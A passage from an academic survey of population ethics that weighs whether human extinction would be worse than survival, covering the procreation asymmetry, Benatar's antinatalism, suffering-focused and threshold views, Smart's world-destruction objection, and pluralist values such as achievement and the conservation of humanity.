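The comparison changes if waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk is 20% now and would fall to 10% in five years. With a constant death rate and 40 years of remaining life expectancy, about 12% of people would die during the wait. Launching now gives people an average of 1,120 more years of life, and waiting gives them about 1,117, so waiting is slightly worse for them. On the total view, if the future is good, halving the risk would easily justify a five-year delay.

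In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually only a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, so he often favours developing it quickly, then pausing briefly before deployment.

Average life expectancy may be a poor guide to what existing people have reason to want. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. But if extra years matter less as life gets longer, at the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, the simple model's 97% limit falls only to about 93%. The gamble also suits old and sick people better than young and healthy ones. Bostrom does not recommend a policy on this basis. In a reply to a commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he described the person-affecting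 stance as one possible component of a more plausible view. His analysis shows that if we care about extinction only because it kills people, we may have reason to risk it when doing so could save enough of them from other causes of death.

### Whether never existing is a loss

Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that would make everyone alive as happy as possible but also infertile. Roberts (2025) discusses a version of the case in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* If everyone takes the pill, existing people have a welfare of +10 and nobody comes after them. If many refuse, existing people have +8, and a great many future people have +10. McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill. Since taking it is better for everyone who exists at the time, he concludes that it must be worse because of what happens to the people who never get to exist.

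Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sake, and even that existing can be better for a person than never existing. But she suggests that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's loss therefore counts, because she exists in the outcome that is bad for her, but the loss of a happy child who is never conceived does not, because she does not exist in the outcome where she misses out. Roberts compares this with how we think about parents, who need not have children but must treat them well if they do.

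On this view, if other things are equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival. In the sample future, however, 20 billion people have terrible lives, and their losses count against survival. Nobody in the extinction outcome is worse off than they would have been if humanity had survived, so by Roberts's principle extinction cannot be the worse outcome.

McMahan objects that if a child's future misery is a reason not to create her, a child's future happiness should be a reason to create him. Roberts replies that this assumes what McMahan needs to prove, that a loss matters just as much when nobody exists to suffer it. This reply answers McMahan's argument, but it does not show that Roberts's distinction is correct. People who find the loss of all future generations terrible have a reason to doubt it.

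### From the asymmetry to extinction

In 2004 Nils Holtug argued that the procreation asymmetry has an unacceptable implication. He imagined that the last few people on Earth could either repopulate it or have no children, and would be equally happy either way.

1. If they repopulate the Earth, some of their descendants will be miserable. Holtug suggests one in every 100,000.
2. Each miserable life makes the outcome worse.
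3. The happy lives make it neither better nor worse.
4. Something bad together with something neutral is bad overall.
5. So it would be better if they had no children and humanity died out.

Holtug found this conclusion very counterintuitive and took it as evidence against the asymmetry. Knutsson endorses Christopher Meacham's reply that the case brings in irrelevant intuitions about the survival of our species. Meacham instead imagines a god who creates a world of happy people who will continue indefinitely, and who can add two more people, one extremely happy and one whose life is slightly worse than nothing. When extinction is not at issue, Meacham no longer finds it counterintuitive that the god should leave out the pair. This weakens Holtug's objection, but the argument for extinction still stands for anyone who counts only welfare.

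Mogensen argues that the conclusion does not follow from the asymmetry. Holtug needs the fourth premise, which he does not state, and defenders of the asymmetry have independent reasons to reject it.

"Neutral" has to mean that the larger population is not better, not worse and not exactly as good as the smaller one. Suppose Afryea has a welfare of 5, and we can add a second person, Beom-seok, at either 5 or 6. If each addition were exactly as good as not adding him, the two additions would be equally good. But adding him at 6 is clearly better, because it is better for him and nobody else is affected.

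Now consider three other outcomes, where a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B adds a life worth living to A, so it is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people exist and C has more welfare, equally shared. C is therefore not worse than A, since if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet C differs from A only in that Afryea loses a unit of welfare, which is bad, and Beom-seok exists, which is supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral change have together produced an outcome that is not worse.

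Broome, who discovered this problem, called this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things. He concluded that adding good lives is not neutral. Several other philosophers kept the neutrality and gave up the principle behind Holtug's fourth premise. Johann Frick later suggested that an outcome's value can depend on which alternatives are available. On his view, if A, B and C are all available, choosing B is unjust to Beom-seok, who could have had 4, so B is worse than A and the argument fails. Mogensen replies that A, B and C could come about naturally, without anyone choosing between them.

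A case with both good and bad lives is closer to extinction.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | – | – |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Outcome D is not better than outcome E, which differs from D only by adding people with good lives. Outcome F seems better than E, because Csaba gains more from the change than Beom-seok loses. If D were better than F, it would then also be better than E, which it is not. So D is not better than F, even though F adds a life that is worse than nothing. In the same way, extinction need not be better than a future in which some people are miserable.

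This reply depends on how bad the miserable lives are. We can apply it to the sample future by first imagining a future in which all 1,000 billion people have a welfare of +1. By neutrality, that future is not worse than extinction. Compared with it, the sample future raises 980 billion people to +10 and lowers 20 billion to −30. If that change is an improvement, the sample future is not worse than extinction either. The change raises total welfare, but someone who thinks that modest gains for happy people cannot make up for terrible suffering will deny that it is an improvement, and for them the reply fails. A drop to −1, as in Mogensen's example, is much easier to accept.

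Greedy neutrality can also swallow up good things.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | – |
| H | 6 | 1 |
| I | 5 | 5 |

I is not better than G, because it only adds a good life. But I is better than H, so H cannot be better than G, even though Afryea gains a unit of welfare and Beom-seok's life is worth living. Mogensen concludes that defenders of the asymmetry may struggle to show that survival is good. Even if survival has some other value, such as the conservation of humanity that Frick has argued for, the neutrality of all the new lives might prevent survival from being better overall.

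The same reasoning seems to apply to the lives of people who already exist. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone tomorrow would also allow 1,000 billion future people to live at +8. Compare this with an imaginary outcome in which the catastrophe kills everyone now alive, but the same 1,000 billion people come into existence afterwards and live at +10. Neutrality implies that the imaginary outcome is not better than extinction. But it is plausibly better than preventing the catastrophe, because future people gain far more in total than the eight billion people alive now lose. If so, preventing the catastrophe is not better than extinction, even though it saves everyone now alive. This is a serious drawback of escaping Holtug's conclusion. It also undermines the cost-effectiveness estimates above, which assume that saving existing people is good regardless of how it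 affects the size of later generations.

### The asymmetry when outcomes are uncertain

These problems arise when we rank outcomes as better or worse. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, asks instead what we ought to choose. In one of his examples, Adam stands for the present generation and has a welfare of 10. We can either create nobody else or create Eve and Cain, who will have good lives, and Abel, who will have a welfare of −1. Abel could complain if we created him, and nobody could complain if we did not, which might seem to imply that we should not create the three of them. Thomas responds with Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that only justify doing it. The happiness of Eve and Cain does not require us to create the group, but it may justify doing so despite Abel's suffering.

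Views differ on what creating good lives can justify. On what Thornley calls very hard views, it can never justify creating bad lives, so Holtug's last people ought not to have children. On hard views, it can justify creating some bad lives but not making people who will exist anyway worse off. On soft views, it can justify both. Thornley considers a case where everyone alive can guarantee a long and wonderful future by making their own lives barely worth living. Hard views forbid this sacrifice, and soft views at most permit it.

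In practice we can only change the probability of extinction, so we need a version of the asymmetry that handles risk. Thomas derives one from three principles. Under each, we should treat two choices the same way if they differ only in a certain respect. The first covers differences in the circumstances in which a person gets a given pair of results from the two options, as long as the probabilities stay the same. The second covers differences in which individuals get those results, as long as the numbers stay the same. The third covers differences in population size, with the same pattern of interests repeated. Thomas shows that, given these principles, what we ought to do under certainty determines what we ought to do under risk.

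He illustrates this with a wide, hard view for choices between two options. We add up three things:

- the change in expected welfare for people who will exist either way
- the change in expected welfare for the other people, up to the number who exist on both options
- the expected welfare of the additional people on the option with more people, but only if it is negative

Suppose the sample future has a 10% risk of extinction, and that our actions change the identity of everyone born later. One project lowers the risk to 9%, which raises the expected number of future people from 900 billion to 910 billion and leaves their average welfare at 9.2. On the total view, the project is worth 92 billion units of welfare. On Thomas's view, the additional 10 billion people add no value because their welfare is positive overall, so the project is worth doing only if it benefits people now alive.

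Another project leaves the risk at 10% but replaces one in every 100 terrible lives with a good one. That improves 200 million lives by 40 units each, which is worth 7.2 billion units after allowing for the chance of extinction. Thomas's view and the total view both assign the project this value, and both can require the present generation to make sacrifices for it. Thomas therefore suggests that many versions of the asymmetry would support work to make bad future lives fewer and less bad. If more than 25% of future lives were terrible, the additional people's total welfare would be negative, and on his view creating them would count against reducing extinction risk.

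Thomas's view gives plausible answers in cases like these, but it faces difficulties when there are more than two options. The asymmetry seems to imply that we can be required to choose one option over a second, and the second over a third, without being required to choose the first over the third. Thomas suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can behave the same way.

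Campbell's *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (2026) raises a broader problem for theories that explain the asymmetry by saying that creating a miserable person results in harm while failing to create a happy one does not. He counts Thomas's theories among these. One of his cases has three options.

| Option | Ella | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 |

On Michael McDermott's theory, a person has a valid objection to an option only if another option is better for her and involves less total harm. Option 1 gives Ella a miserable life, but she is only 10 units worse off than she might have been. Option 2 gives both people lives worth living, but it leaves Fred 999 units worse off than he might have been, since he could have had 1,000 units. Ella therefore has no valid objection to option 1, and we may choose it.

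Campbell proves that any theory of this kind must do at least one of four things. It must permit creating miserable people in cases like this one, permit unlimited harm, sometimes leave us no permissible option, or sometimes forbid creating people with good lives just because those lives could have been better. This is a serious problem for the usual explanation of the asymmetry. But the total view also has unwelcome implications, so Campbell's result does not by itself make that view more plausible.

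### Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm

David Benatar reaches a more extreme conclusion by treating the pain and pleasure within each life asymmetrically. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists to miss it. On his view, the pain in a life therefore makes existing worse for a person than never existing, while the pleasure does not make it better. Since almost every life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is a net harm, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. The argument is meant to apply even to very happy lives, so if it is right, making the future happier would not be enough to make survival good.

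Mogensen finds the same flaw here as in Holtug's argument. The following table shows Csaba's welfare in two periods of his life.

| Outcome | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | – | – |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Great happiness, then mild suffering | 5 | −1 |

Benatar accepts that a life with no suffering, like the one in the second row, is neither a harm nor a benefit compared with never existing. But the life in the third row seems better for Csaba than the one in the second, because the extra happiness outweighs the mild suffering. The life in the third row therefore cannot be worse for him than never existing. Once again, adding something bad to something neutral need not give a bad result.

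This objection shows only that Benatar's conclusion does not follow from his claims about pleasure and pain, even if those claims are true. He also argues that people overestimate how well their lives go. If they do, that is a reason to expect less from the future on any view that counts welfare. But to save his original argument, he would have to deny that a little pain is ever worth enduring for greater happiness at another time. Negative utilitarians, who aim only to minimise suffering, might accept this, but most of us make such trade-offs in our own lives and think we are better off for it.

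## Views that give priority to preventing suffering

Even if happiness can make up for pain within a single life, it is less obvious that one person's happiness can make up for another's agony. Karl Popper wrote that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, and that there is no similar appeal to make a person who is already doing well happier. The bioethics article *Compassionate Principlism* turns this idea into a rule against trading the suffering of some for the happiness of others.

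Suffering-focused views differ in how much priority they give to suffering. On weighted views, a unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness, where *k* is greater than 1. On threshold views, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it, although happiness can outweigh milder suffering. Negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they think one outcome is better than another whenever it contains less suffering.

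| View | What survival adds in the sample future | Is survival better than extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (the total view) | +9,200 billion | Yes |
| Weighted, *k* = 5 | +6,800 billion | Yes |
| Weighted, *k* = 16.3 | About 0 | About equal |
| Weighted, *k* = 50 | −20,200 billion | No |
| Threshold that a life at −30 crosses | A loss that no number of good lives can offset | No |
| Threshold that a life at −30 does not cross | The same as on the total view or a weighted view | Depends on *k* |
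| Negative utilitarianism | −600 billion | No |

On a weighted view, survival adds (9,800 − 600*k*) billion units, which reaches zero when *k* is about 16.3. On a threshold view, the result depends on where the threshold lies. If a life at −30 crosses it, survival would be worse than extinction even if only one of the 1,000 billion future people had such a life.

These figures use only the overall value of each life, but good lives contain suffering too. Suppose a life at +10 contains 14 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, and a life at −30 contains 5 of happiness and 35 of suffering. This makes no difference on the total view. But if we apply the weight to all suffering, and not only to lives that are bad overall, survival adds (13,820 − 4,620*k*) billion units and becomes bad once *k* passes about 3. The negative utilitarian score falls from −600 billion to −4,620 billion, and about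 85% of that comes from suffering within good lives. Someone who gives suffering a modest extra weight can therefore judge the same future good or bad, depending on whether the weight applies only to lives that are bad overall or to all suffering.

### The very repugnant conclusion

The main argument for such views is that, on the total view, enough mild pleasure can make up for any amount of agony. Suppose that in one world, ten billion people each have a welfare of +100 and never suffer, for a total of 1,000 billion. In a second world, 100 billion people live in torment at −100 and another 12,000 billion have lives barely worth living at +1, for a total of 2,000 billion. The second world is therefore better on the total view. Arrhenius named this implication the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

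Giving suffering extra weight doesn't avoid the problem. If *k* is 10, the second world is still better than the first once it has more than 101,000 billion people at +1. DiGiovanni takes this as a reason to adopt a stronger view, and proposes a Perfection Dominance Principle. Suppose everyone in one world experiences something enormously good and nothing bad. According to the principle, this world is no worse than one containing a vast number of beings who experience only terrible things, no matter who else lives in that other world. The amounts of good and bad are finite but can be as large as we like.

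The ordinary Repugnant Conclusion does not conflict with this principle, because the people Parfit imagined never suffer. Accepting a huge population of drab lives therefore does not settle whether to accept tormented lives as well. DiGiovanni adds that accepting torment in exchange for beauty, knowledge or justice looks no better than accepting it in exchange for mild pleasure.

However, in the example that makes the principle attractive, the lives that outweigh the agony are drab. The principle also rules out letting excellent lives outweigh it. It implies that a world of ten billion blissful people is no worse than one with a vast number of tortured people and a million times as many blissful ones. Many people who deny that drab lives can outweigh agony will be unsure whether blissful lives can. The sample future is closer to the case with blissful lives, since its good lives are far from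 drab.

### Pinpricks, large numbers and small risks

One objection assumes that it does not matter morally how suffering is divided between people. The vast amount of suffering in the principle could then consist of pinpricks spread over an enormous number of moments, with no one in torment. It is much harder to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for these pinpricks.

DiGiovanni replies that every view that simply adds up the value of experiences has trouble with large numbers of very mild ones. On the total view, enough brief flickers of the faintest pleasure can outweigh the prolonged torture of real people. A threshold view can avoid this result and also deny that pinpricks add up to torture, because it can give special status only to intense suffering. This answers the objection, but it means that somewhere between a pinprick and torture, a small increase in intensity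 has to turn suffering that happiness can outweigh into suffering that it cannot.

Critics also attribute these intuitions to scope neglect, the same difficulty in grasping large numbers that Broome and Huemer cite in reply to the Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni answers that other biases favour the opposite view. Evolution favours creatures who find life worth living whatever it contains. Many pleasures that we think make up for suffering are valuable partly because they relieve it or distract us from it. And people may hesitate to say that life is bad for fear of sounding ungrateful. Both sides can explain away their opponents' intuitions, so these explanations do little to show which side is right.

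The most serious difficulty concerns risk. Suppose a policy would turn a mediocre world into a near-paradise, but with a one-in-a-trillion chance that one extra person is tortured. If no amount of happiness can outweigh torture, as threshold views hold, and we multiply values by probabilities in the usual way, the policy is bad. DiGiovanni points out that the total view, which adds up welfare, has a similar problem, since a tiny chance of a sufficiently wonderful experience can outweigh the certainty of many lives of agony. But the problem is worse for threshold views, because one tortured life is enough at any probability, whereas on the total view the experience has to be more wonderful the less likely it is.

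A defender of this view could ignore extremely small probabilities. That would make the view easier to accept, but it would not make survival look better, because some future people will almost certainly suffer terribly.

### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen (2022) shows in *The weight of suffering* that we can also derive a threshold view without any premise about whether happiness can outweigh torture. On this view, which he calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, some level of lifetime welfare is so low that adding a single life at that level makes an outcome worse, however many good lives we add with it and however good they are.

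He starts from two claims:

- Some number of lives of unrelieved agony, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- However many wonderful lives we add to a population, we make things worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if they fall only slightly short.

The argument also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that people who are the same in both populations do not affect the ranking.

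Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million mildly bad ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million mildly bad ones. If we keep adding the same comparison, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion mildly bad ones, which contradicts the first claim. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so one tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad lives. Enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any group of wonderful ones, so one tortured life can too.

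Some people find this conclusion plausible in itself because of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room. Some citizens cannot accept this and leave. Mogensen suspects that we sympathise with them because the city is wronging the child, not because we think the happiness is too small to outweigh her suffering. If she lived in a distant country, and the city's happiness did not depend on her suffering but rescuing her would destroy that happiness, he would not react the same way.

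The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, replies that this version is also misleading, because destroying a city may be bad for reasons other than the happiness lost. It suggests imagining instead that nobody exists yet and asking whether to create the city and the child together. It adds that suffering can be far worse than the child's, so a defender of the threshold could set it lower. These criticisms of the example are fair, but they give no independent reason to think that a threshold exists.

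Mogensen does not endorse the threshold view, and he regards its apparent support for extinction as its most serious problem. A total utilitarian can avoid the view by rejecting the claim about agony. Ten billion lives at −100 total −1,000 billion, so 1,100 billion lives at −1 are worse. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Lexical total utilitarians, who rank higher goods above any amount of lower ones, can instead reject the claim that enough slightly bad lives outweigh any number of wonderful ones.

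Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations helps much less. The other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of good ones. The sample future contains 20 billion terrible lives. In a future of 10²⁸ people, an estimate Mogensen cites, ten billion would be one person in 10¹⁸.

A total utilitarian therefore has a consistent answer, but it requires giving up one of the claims that generate the threshold. Those claims concern unimaginable numbers of lives that are only slightly bad, where we should trust our intuitions least. Giving one up seems easier than believing that a single tortured life could make a wonderful future of a trillion people worse than nothing. However, someone more confident that mild misery never adds up to agony has a real argument for a threshold.

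### How people trade suffering against happiness

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants that tested whether these intuitions are common. When asked what mix of happy and unhappy people would make a world good overall, participants on average wanted more happy people than unhappy ones. In other experiments, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This suggests that most people are not negative utilitarians, since they think happiness counts for something.

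It is less clear that participants give suffering extra weight. Reinstein summarises two reviews of the paper obtained by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suggests that the apparent asymmetry could come from the wording. The researchers asked what share of happy people would make a world positive overall. Participants who regarded a wide range of mixtures as roughly neutral would name a high share, but they might name an equally high share of unhappy people if asked what would make it negative. Bruers also notes that participants treated happiness and unhappiness symmetrically when they judged adding one person. The other reviewer doubts that the answers reflect settled moral views. In one experiment, only 35% of participants worked out the total welfare correctly when the people were happy, and 26% when they were unhappy.

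People seem more cautious when they imagine creating a world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding by Caviola's team that people on average wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. If the happy and unhappy lives are equally intense, this corresponds to a *k* of about 100, far above the 16.3 at which survival in the sample future becomes bad. But a few very high answers can greatly raise an average, so this figure may not describe a typical person.

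Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman. Fourteen people imagined pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and none would press it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to many people, for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. Participants may have been objecting to hurting someone, rather than judging that a world with both the pain and the pleasure would be worse. The surveys therefore show that many people hesitate to accept suffering in exchange for happiness, but not whether most people would judge the sample future better or worse than extinction.

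### Smart's objection and Knutsson's reply

R. N. Smart made the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian would have to say that the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would be plainly wicked. He acknowledged that Popper also had principles against intolerance and tyranny, but argued that someone who took the duty to minimise suffering seriously would override them.

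Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarians, who aim for the greatest sum of welfare, face similar objections. Their theory also implies that destroying humanity would be right if the future would contain more suffering than happiness. Even if everyone lived in a paradise without suffering, the theory implies that it would be right to kill them all and replace them with slightly happier beings. Knutsson considers several defenses of either theory, including the reply that such acts would never have the best results in practice, and finds that none works better for traditional utilitarians than for negative utilitarians.

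This is a good reply to a traditional utilitarian who uses Smart's example. The ruler seems wicked mainly because of the killing, and it is hard to explain why killing is wrong if acts are judged only by their results. But the negative utilitarian's axiology faces a separate objection. It implies that an empty world would be better than a paradise in which one person will someday have a mild headache, even if the empty world came about without anyone dying early. A traditional utilitarian can rank one paradise above another without having to rank an empty world above either.

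Knutsson gives a more radical answer. He holds that positive welfare does not exist, so an empty world cannot lack it. When he examines his own experiences, including those others would call the high points of a life, he finds relief and the absence of trouble but nothing above neutral. He grants that other people describe their experiences differently, and that the disagreement may come down to basic judgments about how to label them. His answer will not help anyone who thinks that joy is more than relief.

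Mogensen notes that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously, although many accept some version of Popper's idea that suffering makes a special demand on us. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* argues that this asymmetry has more support among academic philosophers than strict symmetry between happiness and suffering does. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) proposes a version of negative utilitarianism based on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

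### Why human extinction does not follow

Even if negative utilitarianism is true, Smart's argument has a gap. He showed that the death of every human would end human suffering, but the theory counts the suffering of other animals too. As Mogensen observes, the more direct conclusion is that it would be better if *all* beings with welfare ceased to exist. Human extinction would leave other animals behind, and if people had survived, they might have reduced the suffering of wild animals.

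A negative utilitarian has to compare *S* with *X*, and *X* need not be zero, because there could be suffering after human extinction. Knutsson points out that beings capable of suffering could evolve again, and that another civilisation might settle space in our place and cause more suffering than we would. But humans might also spread suffering beyond Earth, so these considerations do not all favour survival. In the sample future, *S* is −600 billion. If extinction left a one-in-three chance of another civilisation whose suffering came to 2,000 billion units, *X* would be about −667 billion, and survival would be less bad.

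A threshold view also doesn't settle whether human extinction would be bad, because it only compares tortured lives with good ones. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that someone can hold this view and also think that killing, violations of rights and the frustration of people's wish to live are bad enough to weigh against extreme suffering. On such a view, how extinction comes about matters a great deal. To draw any conclusion about human extinction from the priority of suffering, we therefore need both a forecast and an account of what else is bad.

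### Why suffering-focused authors oppose raising the risk

DiGiovanni thinks reducing extinction risk may not be worthwhile, but opposes any attempt to increase the risk, because this would go against the most important interests of nearly everyone else. It would also do lasting damage to the cause of reducing suffering by associating it with a threat to everyone. Knutsson agrees that people who want to reduce suffering have strong reasons to compromise with those who have other goals, since cooperation makes each side more likely to achieve what matters most to it.

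An attempt to make extinction more likely could also cause a catastrophe that people survive. The survivors might be less cooperative and less humane, and might still develop technology that could cause suffering on a far larger scale. The result could be worse by suffering-focused standards than if nobody had interfered. Someone who finds a suffering-focused view convincing could also be mistaken, and extinction could then be an enormous and irreversible loss.

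Some of these reasons depend on the likely consequences, so they may seem too weak to rule out something so terrible. But even if an empty future ranks higher, it doesn't follow that anyone may bring it about. DiGiovanni expects that most deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong whatever their results, would count strongly against deliberately raising extinction risk.

These authors recommend reducing s-risks instead. They disagree about how much suffering happiness can outweigh, but preventing extreme suffering without changing who survives is good by all their standards. In the sample future, preventing one in ten of the terrible lives, and changing nothing else, would be worth 60 billion units on both the total view and negative utilitarianism, and 1,200 billion on a weighted view with a *k* of 20. DiGiovanni expects much of this work to involve promoting cooperation, which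 people who care most about human survival also have reason to support.

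## Views that value more than welfare

Pluralist views value things besides welfare, such as achievement, justice or the continuation of what we cherish. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, calls several of these views "additional value views" because they hold that human survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. Additional value views appeal to people who think extinction would be terrible but doubt that adding happy people makes the world better. They might also give us a reason to want humanity to survive even if we expect future lives to be bad.

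### Achievement and knowledge

Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as science, art, politics and sport for its own sake. In Thomas Hurka's version, excellence is the full development of the capacities central to human nature, and it is a different kind of good from welfare. Mogensen gives the example of Achilles, who must choose between a short, glorious life at Troy and a long, contented one at home. The choice is hard because no amount of contentment simply replaces the glory.

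On Hurka's view, excellence has no negative counterpart. People can fail to develop their reason, but their development of it cannot fall below zero. So if we add up everyone's excellence, survival never makes the world worse in this respect, however miserable people are. A mathematician who proves a great theorem in a prison camp still adds to the total. Achievement would then be a reason for survival even in a bad future, although the suffering might outweigh it.

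But Hurka finds it more plausible to average excellence than to add it up. Francis Ford Coppola made *The Godfather*, *The Conversation* and *Apocalypse Now* in the 1970s, and Mogensen suggests that his career would have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980. His later films are achievements too, but they fall below the standard he had set. The same could be true of humanity. Suppose the 120 billion past and present people in the sample future have an average achievement of 5, and the 1,000 billion future people have an average of 3. Survival raises total achievement from 600 billion to 3,600 billion, but lowers the average from 5 to about 3.2.

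On the averaging view, a comfortable but undistinguished future therefore counts against survival. One reason to expect such a future is that comfort and distraction may make people stop striving, as people have long feared. Another is that a humanity that lasts long enough will run out of new achievements, unless the supply is very large. This matters if, as Hurka suggests, the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth the most and repeating it is eventually worth nothing.

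Parfit described people who think that the *highest* achievements in science, art and moral progress matter most, and that these would come in future centuries. If only the highest achievements count, adding people can never make the outcome worse, so survival is always at least as good as extinction. But then the achievements of nearly everyone who ever lives would have no value, which is hard to accept.

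Perfectionism is also difficult to apply to the distant future because human nature may change. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, our descendants include the Eloi, a childlike people who have lost their intellect because they no longer need it. If excellence means realising one's own nature, the Eloi are not failing at anything, and we have no reason to regret what humanity has become. Perfectionists who reject this conclusion, as most would, need a standard of excellence that stays the same when the species changes.

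In an abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton considers the related view that we should postpone extinction to keep rational activity going. He objects that we have reason to make people rational, but not to create rational people. Another problem is that losing a utopia seems terrible and losing a dystopia does not, even though a large dystopia could contain more happiness on balance than a small utopia, and presumably more rational activity.

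### Conserving humanity

Someone who loves an old painting will not want to destroy it to make room for a slightly better one. G. A. Cohen described this bias towards keeping existing valuable things as conservative, though not in the party-political sense. Johann Frick applies it to humanity, which he thinks is valuable for its own sake because of its capacity for language, reason, art and morality. On his view, the right response to that value is partly to want humanity to last. This explains why many people want humanity to continue for a very long time without wanting as many people as possible to be alive at once.

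Finneron-Burns points out that conserving humanity is more complicated than conserving the Great Sphinx, which we can protect without making more sphinxes. People die, so humanity lasts only if new people are created, just as a forest lasts only if new trees grow. We therefore cannot ignore how those new people's lives will go.

What we should conserve also depends on what "humanity" means. If it means our species, we would have grounds to preserve human bodies even if people could no longer reason, whereas if it means our capacities, intelligent machines could carry on without us. Derek Shiller has argued that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds that would have much better lives. Finneron-Burns avoids this conclusion by counting human bodies as part of humanity, and suggests a defence based on Bernard Williams's idea that kinship with our own species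 can matter to us even if it does not matter from the point of view of the universe. This kinship may justify our preference for human descendants, but it does not show that a world with them is better from an impartial standpoint.

Frick does not think the value of humanity can justify survival under all conditions. He wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive, and he allows that future lives not worth living would outweigh or cancel our reason to preserve it. Mogensen asks whether this value could still decide a closer case in favour of survival, where the total view narrowly favours extinction. He doubts it, because Cohen's attitude is appropriate only to things that are good on the whole. An unjust institution is not worth keeping just because it has some fine features. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy, because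 the species had lost its worthy status.

Mogensen's argument seems right when suffering comes from human cruelty or indifference, which reflect badly on humanity. It is less convincing when suffering comes from disease or bad luck. Constant pain does not make a person less worthy of being valued, and suffering may not make a species less worthy either.

Conservatives may also value other species and ecosystems for their own sake, and humans are destroying these quickly. Mogensen cites evidence that animal extinction rates over the last 500 years are at least as high as during the five great mass extinctions, and that losses could reach a similar scale within about 300 years. New species may eventually evolve to replace the lost ones, but for someone who wants to keep what already exists, they would do little to make up for the loss.

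### Attachments, projects and past sacrifices

Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives but everyone else will die 30 days after we do. He expects that many of us would lose interest in much of what we now care about, such as looking for a cure for cancer, even though the disaster would not shorten our own lives. Hiller (2023) explains in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that Scheffler argues we value future generations even more than present ones without noticing it, though our behaviour may suggest that we care little about them.

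If Scheffler is right, the prospect of extinction harms people now alive by making their lives less meaningful. This harm is real, but it falls on a limited number of people and is a poor reason to bring others into existence to suffer. A lonely couple should not have a child for company if they know that the child's life will be wretched. Scheffler wants the chain of generations to continue only in conditions where people can flourish. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, thinks that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. In his view, people simply want successors who will think about them and their work. He regards this wish as reasonable, and even central to an ethical life, but warns that it can become pathological if taken too far.

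Scheffler's argument gives us reason to preserve what we love, but a culture that never changed would satisfy it. Jonathan Bennett thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes unfinished long-term endeavours. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops this into an argument about projects that have a goal. The goal of science is a systematic understanding of nature, so each generation can bring it closer to completion. Art has no such goal and can't be completed, though it may still be good to continue making it.

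The goal must be worthwhile in itself, since there is no reason to complete a pointless project. Knutzen also excludes purely moral goals, such as preventing hunger. If people exist, it is urgent that none of them go hungry, but that is no reason for people to exist. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe might be a reason for people to exist.

To separate this kind of value from welfare, Knutzen compares two futures with the same average welfare. In one, humanity lasts a long time but its culture stagnates. In the other, humanity dies out sooner but reaches its full cultural potential. The longer future contains more total welfare, but Knutzen thinks the shorter one is more meaningful and that we have some reason to choose it.

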